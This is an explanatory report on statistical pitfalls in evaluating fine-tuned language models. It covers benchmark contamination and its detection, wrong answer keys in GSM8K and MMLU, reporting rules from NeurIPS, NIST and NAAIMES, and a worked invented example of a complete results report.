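It also matters whether the answer leaked along with the question. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the two cases and gives an MMLU example of each. One test question appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data of Llama models. Another matches a web page that has neither the options nor the answer. Leaking only the question is less harmful, though a model may still benefit from having seen it.

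### A matched copy of GSM8K

The most direct way to measure memorisation is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and see how far scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models, working from GSM8K examples that take the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. After another quality check, it dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, leaving 1,205 problems, called GSM1k.

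People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Given four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems versus 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

In tests between April and July 2024, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both tests. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it hadn't only memorised answers.

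The two tests contain different questions, so a paired comparison can't reduce the noise in a drop. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the drop is about 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop is clearly real, but a 2-point drop in one model could be chance. The pattern across whole model families is stronger evidence than a small drop in one model.

Memorisation probably explains only part of the drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was only 0.36 (the abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation). The Llemma models' scores barely fell, even though the models gave the test text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The drops may also come from developers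 training on similar problems or picking checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

These results cover models from mid-2024, and testing newer ones the same way requires access to GSM1k. The team promised to publish it by June 2025, but Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, still lists it as data that can't be redistributed. Braun also notes that most benchmarks have no matched copy like GSM1k.

### Does contamination cancel out?

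A team can argue that contamination in the original training data doesn't matter for its comparison, because the baseline and the new method start from the same base model and subtracting one score from the other removes the unfair advantage they share.

To check this, divide each model's right answers into those it reaches by reasoning and the extra ones it gets only from memory:

gain = (change in reasoning) + (change in memory)

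The argument holds only if the second term is zero. In this invented GSM8K example, the baseline solves 893 problems by reasoning and answers another 30 from memory, which gives the running example's 70.0%.

| What the new method changed | Solved by reasoning | Extra from memory | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 919 | 30 | 26 problems |
| Recall only | 893 | 56 | 26 problems |
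| Better reasoning, lost recall | 919 | 4 | 0 problems |

The first two rows show the same 2-point gain, and adding seeds or paired tests cannot distinguish them. In the last row, a real improvement does not show up in the score.

Even if fine-tuning doesn't change how many test answers a model has memorized, contamination makes real gains look smaller. A model that already answers 10% of the test correctly from memory can't improve on those questions, so a method that would otherwise add 2 points adds about 1.8.

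### Fine-tuning that brings out memorised answers

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026), Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen its test questions. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and checked whether it wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Questions | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
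| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen could complete none of the questions in the two newest sets. The Minerva Math result shows that models don't always memorise public benchmarks.

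The next experiment concerned random rewards, which had raised this model's MATH-500 score in the reinforcement-learning papers discussed earlier. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, so the model can't have seen them. They trained on 700 expressions and checked progress on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. Because the answers have many decimal places, a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. They used a graded one instead:

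reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the paper adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.4 scores 0.78.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for matching a common wrong answer, training was unstable, and the small gains on 5-step problems faded on 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. On MATH-500, however, random rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer had both raised Qwen's score.

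Wu and colleagues trace the MATH-500 gains to the training algorithm, which discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its old value. Within that range, random rewards push the probability up as often as down, and the algorithm pushes it back if it leaves. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token can only leave its range at the bottom, and the algorithm only pushes it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen tokens that already had a high probability, including those in memorised solutions.

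There is strong evidence that Qwen saw MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gains from random rewards. The long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem from competition questions, as well as being new, and the reward was also different. New problems matched to MATH-500, as GSM1k is to GSM8K, would be a cleaner test. The chat template also accounts for part of the MATH-500 gain. The study didn't include any of the four benchmarks here, so it shows that fine-tuning could bring out memorised answers on them, but not that it has.

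### Fine-tuning that overwrites memorised answers

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, and deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test to the training text. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At about 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

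The team then fine-tuned these models on MATH's training split and measured the loss on the test solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for models that had seen more than 10. On problems with changed numbers, however, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the test, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test loss. Anyone who looked only at the original test would have concluded that the fine-tuning did harm.

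How far this carries over to larger models is uncertain. A clean model of this size solves almost no MATH problems, so nearly all of a contaminated model's correct answers come from memory. A higher loss on the reference solutions also doesn't always mean fewer right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kocyigit in which fine-tuning on the training split improved test results. In that experiment, the test questions had entered during a later round of training.

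The amount of contamination also matters. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* inserts individual questions at random places in the training data. This is closer to an accidental leak than repeating a whole test set is. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, both experiments found that further training on fresh text weakens the effect of a leak.

An unchanged average can hide changes in both directions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that try to suppress memorised answers. Researchers usually judge these methods by whether the contaminated model's average score returns to that of a clean model. If a method leaves the chance of a correct answer 20 points too high on half the questions and pushes it 20 points too low on the other half, the average gap is zero, but no question matches the clean model. Hou and colleagues estimate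 the chance of solving each question from repeated answers and compare the two models question by question. A fine-tuning team rarely has a clean copy of its base model, so it can usually only count the questions the model newly gets right or wrong after fine-tuning.

### New leaks through the fine-tuning data

Even if a base model's contamination cancels out, the comparison can fail if the fine-tuning data contains test material. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops on GSM1k, although it gave the GSM8K test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that this scoring model passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions even if the problems themselves were never in the data, but they did not test this.

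Synthetic data could have a similar effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce much of MATH-500 from memory, so a team that uses such a model to write new competition problems may end up training on test problems without having copied any itself.

Contamination skews a comparison even when both methods train on the same leaky data. If LoRA and the new method both train on 50 leaked GSM8K problems, the method that fits its training data more closely will memorize more of the answers and score higher on the test for that reason alone.

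### How to find a leak

The usual check for contamination searches the training data for runs of words, called n-grams, that also appear in the test questions. The developers of GPT-3 searched for runs of 13 words. This takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it can miss copies with small changes. For example, one GSM8K problem, about a man who writes letters to two friends, is 20 words long and contains eight runs of 13 words. All eight include the word "friends", so changing it to "cousins" leaves no match.

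Other methods work without the training data, and Braun compares several. Each has its own blind spot.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | The training data | Reworded questions |
| Probability of the test text | The model's token probabilities | Most single questions, because the signal is weak |
| Original question order against shuffled orders | The model's token probabilities | Questions that leaked one at a time or in reworded form |
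| Completing cut-off questions | The model's replies | Questions the model has seen but can't recite |
| Canary string, a unique marker in the benchmark's files | Makers who planted it before publication | Older benchmarks, and copies without the marker |
| Reworded questions | Careful rewriting | Leaks of similar rewordings |
| Fresh matched questions | New questions of equal difficulty | Small effects, because of the noise |

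The order test works because a model should not favor the benchmark's original question order unless it has seen the file. Probability tests are easier to misread. When researchers compare old questions with new ones, the two sets differ in topic and style as well as in whether the model saw them. Braun cites work in which a classifier separated such sets well without using the model.

Braun's method looks in a model's internal activations for signs that the model has seen the test data. Its results were inconclusive even on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The one significant result lost significance, with p rising from 0.0075 to 0.0745, once the calculation included all the variance. Failing to detect contamination is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

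A fine-tuning team has its own training data, which these methods assume is unavailable. The team can search it for runs of words that also appear in the test questions, then use a model that compares meanings to find the closest training example for each test question, and read the closest pairs.

### Reworded WinoGrande questions and leaked ARC questions

Rewording a test can cause a large drop in scores that has nothing to do with memorization. *WinoWhat* rewrote the WinoGrande development sentences so that the blank comes last, and every model's score fell. LLaMA 2 70B went from 78% to 70%, LLaMA 2 7B from 69% to 58%, and Gemma 2 27B from 66% to 56%.

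Memorisation can't explain much of this. According to *WinoWhat*, an earlier search found only 1.1% of the development questions online, or about 14. A model that would get 78% of those right anyway gains about three answers by memorising all 14, which raises its score by 0.2 points. The researchers also compared WinoGrande with the older Winograd questions, many of which are known to be in training data, and concluded that memorisation had a minimal effect.

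The rewording also changed the scoring. In the original form, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the words after the blank, and in the new form it compares the probabilities of the two candidates. Language models drafted the new sentences, and people corrected 433 of them. All three reviewers accepted 85 of 100 sampled sentences. The drop shows that WinoGrande scores depend heavily on the form of the sentence, so it is worth testing a fine-tuning gain in both forms.

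The 2023 contamination report also found leaked ARC test questions in training data and charted them by subject. But a count of leaked questions doesn't show how much they raise a score. Measuring that would require a set of new questions matched to ARC-Challenge, as GSM1k is matched to GSM8K.

### How many answer keys are wrong

Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts recorded five kinds of error: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, more than one correct option, and a wrong answer key. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in the checked set, called MMLU-Redux, had an error. Weighting each subject by its size in MMLU lowers the estimate for the whole benchmark to 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

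The paper reports that these errors change which model ranks first, but the changes are smaller than they look. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first when only the error-free questions counted. However, only 43 questions were left, and Llama tied for first with three other models. The original ranking also included more models than the new one. All ten models in the new ranking answered between 37 and 40 of the 43 questions correctly.

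Published estimates of GSM8K's error rate range from about 2% to 10%. *KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys of 1,000 test problems with answers from OpenAI's o3 and found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions. In one problem with a wrong key, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key is 150 because its solution adds 4 and 1 instead of 4 and 4.

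Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) tried to build "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a perfect score is possible. They gave each question to several strong models, read every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the key or removed the question where needed. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K problems and corrected one, which is 9% of the sample, though their text gives an error rate of 5%. One removed problem mentions ten cow stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

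Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right, which suggests the question is faulty. With this method, an expert found 16 faulty GSM8K problems beyond the 88 out of 997 that the platinum revision had already marked. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as a program that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00".

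| Source | Questions checked | Faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 1,000 from GSM8K | 2% | Wrong key or ambiguous question |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 300 from GSM8K | 9% | Wrong key or badly written question |
| Truong and colleagues | 997 from GSM8K | 10% | The same, plus grading faults |
| Gema and colleagues | 5,700 from MMLU | 6.49% after weighting | Five kinds of error |
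| *WinoWhat* | 1,267 from WinoGrande | 6.5% | Bad grammar, or a question that breaks the test's rules |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The GSM8K figures are also probably too low, because a search based on models' mistakes can't find questions where every model agrees with the wrong key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) similarly warns about its counts for older benchmarks.

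### What wrong keys do to a small gain

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, t the share of sound questions that a model gets right, and w the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Its measured accuracy is

(1 − e) × t + e × w

and the measured gain between two models is

(1 − e) × (change in t) + e × (change in w)

If the errors are random, both models match the wrong keys equally rarely, and the measured gain is slightly smaller than the true one. With 2% of the keys wrong, a true gain of 2 points shows up as 1.96. On MMLU, gains shrink a little more because a better model is also less likely to pick a wrong option that the key marks as correct. If MMLU's 6.49% error rate came entirely from randomly chosen wrong letters, a true 1-point gain would measure 0.91 points, and detecting it would take about 20% more questions.

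Systematic errors in an answer key can create a gain. Truong and colleagues found GSM8K keys that treat compound growth or depreciation as a fixed amount each year. Suppose 20 test problems and some of the training problems have this mistake. A base model that compounds correctly is marked wrong on all 20. A model fine-tuned on the training split may learn the mistaken method and be marked right on them, which adds 1.5 points to its score for making the same error as the key.

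Near the ceiling, even a few wrong keys limit how large a real gain can be. Suppose 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems (2%) have wrong keys, and the baseline is marked correct on 1,279, or 97.0%. A model that solved every sound problem and never matched a wrong key would score 1,293, which is 14 more than the baseline, or 1.1 points. If a paper reports a 2-point gain, the new model was marked correct on 1,305 problems and must have matched at least 12 wrong keys. At a baseline of 70%, the same 26 keys hardly matter.

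Some of the faulty GSM8K questions are only ambiguous, and a model can get them right by guessing which reading the answer key's author had in mind. That leaves more room for gains, but gains from such guessing don't reflect arithmetic skill. On the platinum version of GSM8K, a model can in principle score 100%, so a gain near the top is easier to interpret.

A team that corrects the answer keys itself should check every question that either model missed, without knowing which model missed it, and report scores with both the original and the corrected keys. If it reads only the questions its new model missed, it will fix the wrong keys that hurt the new model and leave those that hurt only the baseline.

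### What a contaminated benchmark is still good for

A low score on a contaminated test is still informative. If a model could have memorised GSM8K but solves only 40% of it, its arithmetic is poor. Teams can also keep using the test to catch broken training runs or parser bugs, which often move scores by tens of points. A gain on a contaminated test is a reason to run both models on a fresh one, where a paired comparison works because they answer the same questions.

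The size of the fresh test matters. Suppose the new method in the running example gains 2.0 points on GSM8K, and the team can also run 1,205 fresh problems. It could report the result like this:

- GSM8K, original 1,319 problems: +2.0 points
- GSM8K without the 28 problems that resemble the fine-tuning data: +1.7 points
- 1,205 fresh problems: +0.9 points (95% interval −1.7 to 3.5)
- Original training data of the base model: not available for checking

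By Wang's rule, the 1.1-point difference between the first and third gains has a standard error of about 1.8, so it doesn't show that memorization produced the gain. The result on fresh problems doesn't show a gain either. The team can report a 2-point gain on GSM8K, but its cause is unresolved. To find the cause, the team could write or buy several thousand more fresh problems, or repeat the experiment on a second family of base models, as Wu and colleagues recommend. If the gain appears only in the family that can recite the test, memorization is the more likely explanation.

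## What reporting rules ask, and a complete report

Conferences and government institutes publish rules and advice on reporting benchmark results. A paper could follow all of them and still not mention training seeds or how much its authors tuned the baseline.

### Which rules are binding

The reporting rule that fine-tuning researchers are most likely to meet is the checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Authors must submit their answers with the paper, and reviewers can see them. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors must answer it, but they may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the example NeurIPS offers is that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) remind reviewers that some "no" answers are typically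 not grounds for rejection. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires its reproducibility checklist only in the final version of an accepted paper.

The other documents are voluntary. NIST's AI centre released the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary. The draft is probably still not final. Other governments' institutes were linking to the January version in July, and the centre's news page listed no final version in early December, though that page may be incomplete. The centre's newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is instead about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

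The July document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on finished models, and it does not cover how to interpret the results.

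For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who use results, and designed a standard record for a benchmark score. Their website fills in these records automatically from public sources and shows which fields are missing. It does not give grades or set a pass mark.

| | NeurIPS checklist (2024 wording) | NAAIMES | Evaluation Cards |
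|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | One of several things error bars may capture, with no minimum number | Not covered | Outside the reproducibility check |
| Uncertainty | Type, source and calculation of error bars | Standard errors or intervals, and several answers per question | Ignored when flagging scores that differ |
| Baselines | How the authors chose their settings | The same scoring for every model | Differences in set-up between reports |
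| Contamination | No question about it | Consider the risk, which private questions reduce | A heading in the full framework |

### What a paper can leave out and still comply

Under the 2024 NeurIPS wording, quoted by Recht (2025) in *Standard error of what now*, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the data split, the initial values or the whole run, but they may choose the source. Suppose a team trains one model, runs it on GSM8K five times at a temperature of 0.7, and states that its error bars show the variation between evaluation runs. The team has complied in full, even though its error bars capture only decoding noise.

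NIST's draft covers more of the noise in a test of a finished model. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to account for variation from the sampling of answers and the choice of questions, and to consider publishing question-by-question results along with the averages. NIST AI 800-3 gives statistical methods for these two sources of variation, which do not include differences between training runs.

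A "run" can mean either training a model or evaluating one that is already trained. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run every task several times, and used five runs per task in their study of 14 leading models. They warn that a single run can give a badly wrong estimate of what a model can do. These runs repeat the evaluation of one finished model, so a paper that reports "five runs" may have trained its method only once.

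NAAIMES gives the strictest advice on selection. It says evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another, and suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On GSM8K's test set, that would leave 264 to 396 problems for reporting, and by Wang's rule a gain would have to exceed about 4.5 to 5.5 points to be significant. NAAIMES adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. A team working on GSM8K can do better by tuning on some of the 7,473 training problems and keeping the whole test set for the final score.

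None of these documents requires equal tuning budgets. The baselines that NAAIMES recommends are human or AI scores that help readers judge whether 10% on a hard test is good. The NeurIPS question about settings comes closest, since a truthful answer would reveal if researchers had tried thirty learning rates for their own method and one for LoRA.

### How far practice follows

In November 2024, Anthropic called the question of whether one model's lead over another is real "surprisingly understudied". *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used a statistical test to compare models. Those papers introduce benchmarks, so the figure for fine-tuning papers could be higher or lower. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the frequent flaws that audits have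 found in widely used benchmarks for AI agents, a newer kind of test.

Reuel and colleagues examined nearly 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They first checked whether each result came with the settings needed to rerun the evaluation. For ordinary benchmarks, they required only the temperature and the token limit. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6%, and a limit that cuts off one model's replies more often than another's can produce a 2-point gain by itself.

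Developers documented their own results less fully than outside parties did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both, the outside reports gave 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' reports gave none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the fields in the full schema, and no benchmark had a link to a plan registered before the evaluation.

These percentages count only information recorded in the public databases. A temperature reported only in a paper's appendix would count as missing, so some results are better documented than the survey suggests, though this is little help to a reader comparing scores on a leaderboard.

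Different organisations also often report different scores for the same model. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, especially on small benchmarks, because the threshold ignores sampling noise. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so even this rough check is impossible for the rest.

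### Three meanings of "±"

In a paper that reports "72.0 ± 0.7", the 0.7 may be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval, and these can differ by a factor of almost three on the same data.

Suppose a team trains a method with five seeds and gets GSM8K scores of 71.4, 72.6, 71.9, 72.9 and 71.2. The mean is 72.0, and the squared distances from it add up to 2.18. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.74. Dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 0.33. The team multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, because it estimated the spread from only five scores, and gets a 95% confidence interval of 72.0 ± 0.92.

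| Printed result | What the ± is | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 72.0 ± 0.74 | Standard deviation | How far one run typically falls from the mean |
| 72.0 ± 0.33 | Standard error | How far the mean of five runs typically falls from the recipe's true average |
| 72.0 ± 0.92 | 95% confidence interval | A range likely to contain the recipe's true average |

A reader who mistakes one of these measures for another can draw the wrong conclusion. If the paper prints 0.33 without a label and the reader takes it for a standard deviation, two seeds per method will seem enough to detect a true gain of 1 point, when the real standard deviation of 0.74 means nine are needed. If the reader takes 0.33 for a confidence interval, a true average of 71.5 will seem ruled out, although the real interval extends down to 71.1.

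Adding runs also shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. Twenty runs with the same spread would still have a standard deviation of 0.74, but a standard error of 0.17. Readers therefore can't compare an unlabelled ± between two papers, even if both used the same recipe.

As of 2024, NeurIPS asks authors to state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. If they haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed, they should preferably report a "2-sigma" bar instead of claiming a 96% interval. This is sensible, but with five runs, an interval of two standard errors either side of the mean contains the true average only about 88% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed.

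All three figures leave out the noise from the choice of test problems, which a paper may report after the ± instead. A label such as "72.0 (standard deviation 0.74 over five training seeds, same test problems)" removes the ambiguity.

### The invented result, reported in full

Here is the earlier comparison as it might appear in a complete report, with all values invented. The team has now trained each method with five seeds and given LoRA as many tuning runs as its own method.

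| Benchmark | Final runs per method | LoRA, mean (SD) | New method, mean (SD) | Mean gain in points | 95% interval | Questions won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (main benchmark) | 5 | 70.0 (0.64) | 72.0 (0.74) | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 191 / 125 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 80.9 (0.80) | 81.3 (0.80) | 0.4 | −1.0 to 1.8 | 106 / 94 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 78.7 (0.70) | 79.8 (0.70) | 1.1 | −0.3 to 2.5 | 120 / 88 |
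| MMLU (preliminary) | 3 | 65.4 (0.30) | 65.9 (0.30) | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1,660 / 1,520 |

SD is the standard deviation across training seeds. A question counts as won if the new method solved it in more of its runs than LoRA did, and as lost if LoRA solved it in more. The intervals account for noise from both the training runs and the questions.

The rest of the report covers what the scores can't show.

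| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Tuning of the baseline | 14 runs per method. Both methods tried eight learning rates, doubling from 2e-5 to about 2.6e-3. LoRA's other six runs varied its scaling factor, and the new method's other six went to a version the team abandoned. Neither method's best rate was at the edge of the range. |
| Selection rule | The team chose settings on 1,000 questions held out from the GSM8K and WinoGrande training splits, then trained with fresh seeds. Scores are means over all the finished runs, using the last checkpoint of each. The team named GSM8K as the main benchmark in a dated file before the first run, and planned no benchmarks beyond these four. |
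| Evaluation conditions | Same software, task versions, chat template, parser and hardware for both methods. No worked examples, temperature zero, limit of 2,048 tokens. The limit cut off 0.3% of LoRA's GSM8K replies and 0.2% of the new method's. With eight worked examples for both methods, the GSM8K gain was 1.7 points. |
| Contamination check | The team searched the fine-tuning data for test questions and close rewordings, and removed nine GSM8K matches before training. The base model's original training data is not public. On 800 new problems written to match GSM8K, the gain was 1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5). |
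| Unfinished runs | Two of the five MMLU evaluations for each method are still running. The team will replace the preliminary row when they finish. |
| Released files | Right or wrong for every question in every finished run, all replies, prompts, seeds and training settings. |

The GSM8K gain holds up. Its standard error combines the spread between seeds with a question part of 0.6 points:

√((0.64² + 0.74²)/5 + 0.6²) = 0.74

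Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.5 points either way. The more cautious multiplier of 2.3 would widen the interval to between 0.3 and 3.7, still above zero. The team named this benchmark in advance, so its result needs no correction for the other three. The gain on the new problems is about as large, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, although the interval for that gain only just excludes zero.

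The WinoGrande gain has mostly disappeared. In the first version of this example, the new method led by 1.5 points, 81.5 to 80.0. Tuning raised LoRA's score by 0.9 points, and averaging over five seeds lowered the new method's by 0.2, leaving a lead of 0.4 points, which is well within the noise. The interval still includes a true gain of up to 1.8 points, so the team should write that it has not shown a gain on WinoGrande, not that the method has no effect there.

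In the original table, the evidence for the WinoGrande gain was only slightly weaker than for the GSM8K gain, with z of 1.3 against 1.6 by Wang's rule. No statistical test on those two trained models could have predicted which gain would survive, because the tuning and the seeds made the difference.

### What it costs a small laboratory

The complete report took 38 training runs, 28 for tuning and 10 for the final scores, while the first version took two. On one GPU, which may be all a small laboratory has, 38 runs take just under five days at 3 hours each and about 16 months at 300 hours each.

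Critics object that the expense of strict reporting rules would shut out small laboratories. The organisations that write the rules partly agree. NeurIPS accepts expense as a valid reason to omit error bars. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise.

When fine-tuning, a team should tune the learning rate before running extra seeds, because the learning rate changed LoRA's score far more than the seed did in Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiment. A team comparing two methods with only 12 runs should probably try four widely spaced rates for each method, then train each method twice more at its best rate with new seeds. Two seeds are too few to measure the spread, but the average of the two new runs avoids the winner's curse, and a large gap between them suggests that scores vary a lot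 from seed to seed. This plan takes less than a third of the compute of the full design.

Using smaller models saves the most computing. A training step on a model with 1 billion weights takes roughly an eighth as much as on a model with 8 billion, so all 38 runs would take about as much computing as five runs of the larger model. But a gain on a small model may not carry over to the larger one. One pair of runs on the larger model can cast doubt on the result, though one pair is too noisy to confirm a gain of 2 points.

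Dropping benchmarks saves substantial money only when each one needs its own training data. In the invented example, the same trained models produce all four sets of scores, so dropping three benchmarks would not reduce the number of training runs. The better reason to concentrate on one benchmark is that a team that names it in advance doesn't have to correct for several tests.

Releasing the result for every question costs almost nothing. Small labs may benefit more than large ones, because two groups that each ran two seeds of the same recipe on the same questions can pool their results. But readers can't tell from published answers what LoRA would have scored at a better learning rate.

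The easiest reply is to make a modest claim, which needs only the original two runs. The team can write that one model trained with the new method solved 26 more GSM8K problems than one model trained with LoRA, and report the paired test. This claim is true, and it is enough for someone choosing between those two models. It makes the paper less appealing, though, because most readers want to know about the method. If reviewers prefer bold claims to careful ones, a checklist won't prevent a small laboratory that reports honestly from being at a disadvantage.

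The objection holds when a method matters only for large models, or when runs vary a great deal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 seeds for their largest effect and could not afford them, and testing a smaller model would not have answered their question about the model they were building. In such cases, no cheaper design would supply the missing evidence. Expense is then a fair reason for a reviewer to accept a paper based on single runs, provided that the title and abstract make a claim about the trained models and not the method.
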